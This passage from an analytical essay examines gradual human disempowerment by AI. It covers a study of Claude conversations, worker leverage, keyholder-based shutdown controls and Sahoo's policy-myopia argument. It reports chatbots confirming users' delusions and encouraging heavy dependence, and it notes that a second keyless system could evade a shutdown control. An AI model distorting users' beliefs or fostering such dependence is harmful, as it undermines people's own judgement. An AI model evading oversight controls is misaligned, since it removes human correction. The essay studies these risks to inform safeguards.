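Losing this much leverage looks like a move into fatalism, although this is an inference from the definitions of grid and group. Grid would rise as AI-run institutions set the terms on which people get money, housing and news, and people had nobody to bargain with. Group would fall as people lost colleagues, unions and business partners who needed them. Mary Douglas described much the same path for poor people after new landlords took their land and left them without allies.

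But people can lose their jobs without losing their friends. A former warehouse worker on a basic income might spend his week coaching a football team and running an allotment society. He would have strong ties and few orders to follow, and would be a fatalist only when dealing with the benefits agency and large companies. The inference would look wrong if people like him formed more associations and used them to challenge those institutions.

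Surveys about control offer limited support. In 2025 Pew Research Center surveys, more than half of American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. That fits the high-grid half of fatalism. But more than half also wanted more control, which suggests that many had not given up. The answers also don't show whether respondents had allies.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence, from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

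They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

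| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands it many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates and puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users had apparently acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to a chatbot to say that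 its advice went badly.

Some of the conversations resemble fatalism. Users asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's words unchanged and came back for the next instruction. Most of those who relied heavily on the AI had only partial support from other people, and a substantial share had lost that support or didn't mention any. Some dismissed their family or therapist as no help.

In other ways these users were the opposite of fatalists, who trust nobody. They trusted the AI a great deal and usually asked for its direction, and some called it "Master". Their relationship with the AI is closer to a hierarchy with one subordinate, who can leave by closing the chat window. The study also can't show whether chatbots isolate people or isolated people turn to chatbots, because it covers single conversations and has no comparison with people who don't use AI.

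Among conversations that users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though it may be partly because different kinds of people were leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but people who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. This is a problem for the market part of a clumsy solution, because customers can't punish a company for harm they haven't noticed.

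The study shows that some people willingly hand over personal judgement to AI, which is a small part of gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection to the larger process, though they haven't tested it. If people who defer to AI in this way outcompete people who work alone, more of the economy's and culture's output could stop reflecting anyone's values.

### Acting while people still have leverage

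One reply to the objection is that workers can use their leverage before it disappears. While studios still needed them, actors won a right to withdraw consent for their digital replicas during a strike. If wages rise before they collapse, workers may soon have an unusually good chance to make such deals. But a contract will protect them later only if a court will enforce it and the other side still has something to lose.

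People can also protect the resources that let each group act independently. A union needs a strike fund, small firms need computing power that a rival can't cut off, and regulators need their own experts. Independence doesn't always require private money. The legal aid lawyers who challenged Robodebt were publicly funded, but the minister they were challenging couldn't simply stop the case.

A more ambitious reply is to prefer measures that keep institutions dependent on people. But dependence that exists only because of a legal requirement is much weaker than dependence on people to do the work. An airline that can't fly without pilots has to negotiate with them, while one that needs pilots only because the law requires them can lobby to change the law.

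Engineers could make some legal dependence harder to escape. An AI system that runs a city's police drones, for instance, might shut down each month unless seven of twelve independent keyholders renewed its permission to operate. The city would then need the keyholders' agreement in practice as well as in law. It could still build a second system without keys, so inspectors would have to look for one. The keyholders would also be a small, powerful group, and the city might choose people who always agree with it.

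### Are limits on AI only stopgaps?

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because people will have reasons to evade them and countries that reject them may pull ahead. This seems right for broad limits, such as requiring a person to approve every business decision. It is less convincing where the drawbacks of human involvement are small compared with what it protects. For example, a country could require human judges for prison sentences without losing much economic growth. People have also kept some economically costly limits for a long time, including bans on child labour. But voters, unions and inspectors uphold those bans, so their survival is little evidence of what would happen to limits after people lost their leverage.

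A stopgap can still be worth having if people use the time to build something better, as Kulveit and colleagues say. But the AI delegates they propose could also weaken people, because a delegate that negotiates for someone may come to understand the deal much better than that person does.

### Sahoo's argument about short-sighted policy

*Memetic Capture* expresses doubt that governments would use the extra time well. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, March 2026) argues that the habit of dealing with visible crises before less visible structural risks itself removes people from decisions once very capable AI is selecting information and allocating resources.

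Imagine a finance ministry with an analyst who studies how AI affects tax revenue. AI-driven news feeds amplify whatever makes people angry, so the ministry moves her to a new emergency every few months. After several years, nobody there can do her old job. The ministry's own deliberations seem slow, so it buys forecasts from an AI company, and nobody can check them. The AI system still optimizes for the values its designers gave it, even if the public's values have changed.

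Sahoo thinks the usual remedies fail because they require the abilities that people are losing. A right to contest a decision doesn't help an office where no one understands the decision. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions and guaranteed attention to high-impact issues extend this to between 25 and 35 years.

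The figures follow from the assumptions he built into the simulation, so they aren't a forecast. Even if they are accurate, they are less discouraging than he suggests, because a delay of roughly a decade is almost as long as Nocera Inferiore needed to get from a landslide to protective works.

He also goes too far in calling short-sighted policy the primary mechanism. The hundred thousand shopkeepers would delegate their decisions to a program even under a far-sighted government. Public attention to a crisis also sometimes leads to lasting reform, as it did after the chemical fire on the Rhine. More plausibly, repeated emergencies can wear down the staff who would otherwise notice a slow loss of influence.

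Sahoo's own remedies are more demanding. He wants prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change, human deliberation on some major decisions, and separate forums where regions and generations discuss their values. He would also restrict flows of money and influence between the economy, politics and culture, for example by limiting corporate political speech. He accepts that all this would be slow and wasteful.

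The protected budgets would help keep a voice independent, but they would also make it harder for voters to correct a prevention agency that wasted money. The restrictions between systems need care too, because people in a clumsy process have to answer one another. They can stop a company from funding a campaign group, but they shouldn't stop it from replying to the group. If institutions find it rational to bypass people, as Sahoo argues, someone has to impose these measures while they still have the leverage to do so.

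### When a clumsy approach would fail

A clumsy approach would fail if the most powerful party could leave it as easily as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. An AI company that no longer needed a country's workers, customers or electricity could leave its consultations just as easily. A designer therefore also has to ask how soon AI could replace what each party would lose by leaving.

Separate voices would also stop correcting one another if they all relied on the same AI supplier. Suppose a regulator, a union and a tenants' group use one company's model to read documents and draft replies. They might still argue at every meeting, but a hidden bias in the model could affect all of them, and the company could cut them all off at once. It would help if they used different suppliers or ran open-weight models themselves.

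A slow process could be just as damaging. If AI replaced a workforce in five years, and talks took as long as they did in Nocera Inferiore, workers who could strike when the talks began would have lost that power by the end. They would need an agreement at the start that nobody could hand more of the disputed work to AI until the talks ended.

*Memetic Capture* describes the hardest case, in which people no longer want to object. Random checks can't show whether people would have welcomed a change if they hadn't had years of AI advice. A society could keep some juries, councils and schools that decide without AI, to give people a comparison, but this would help only if people cared about the difference.
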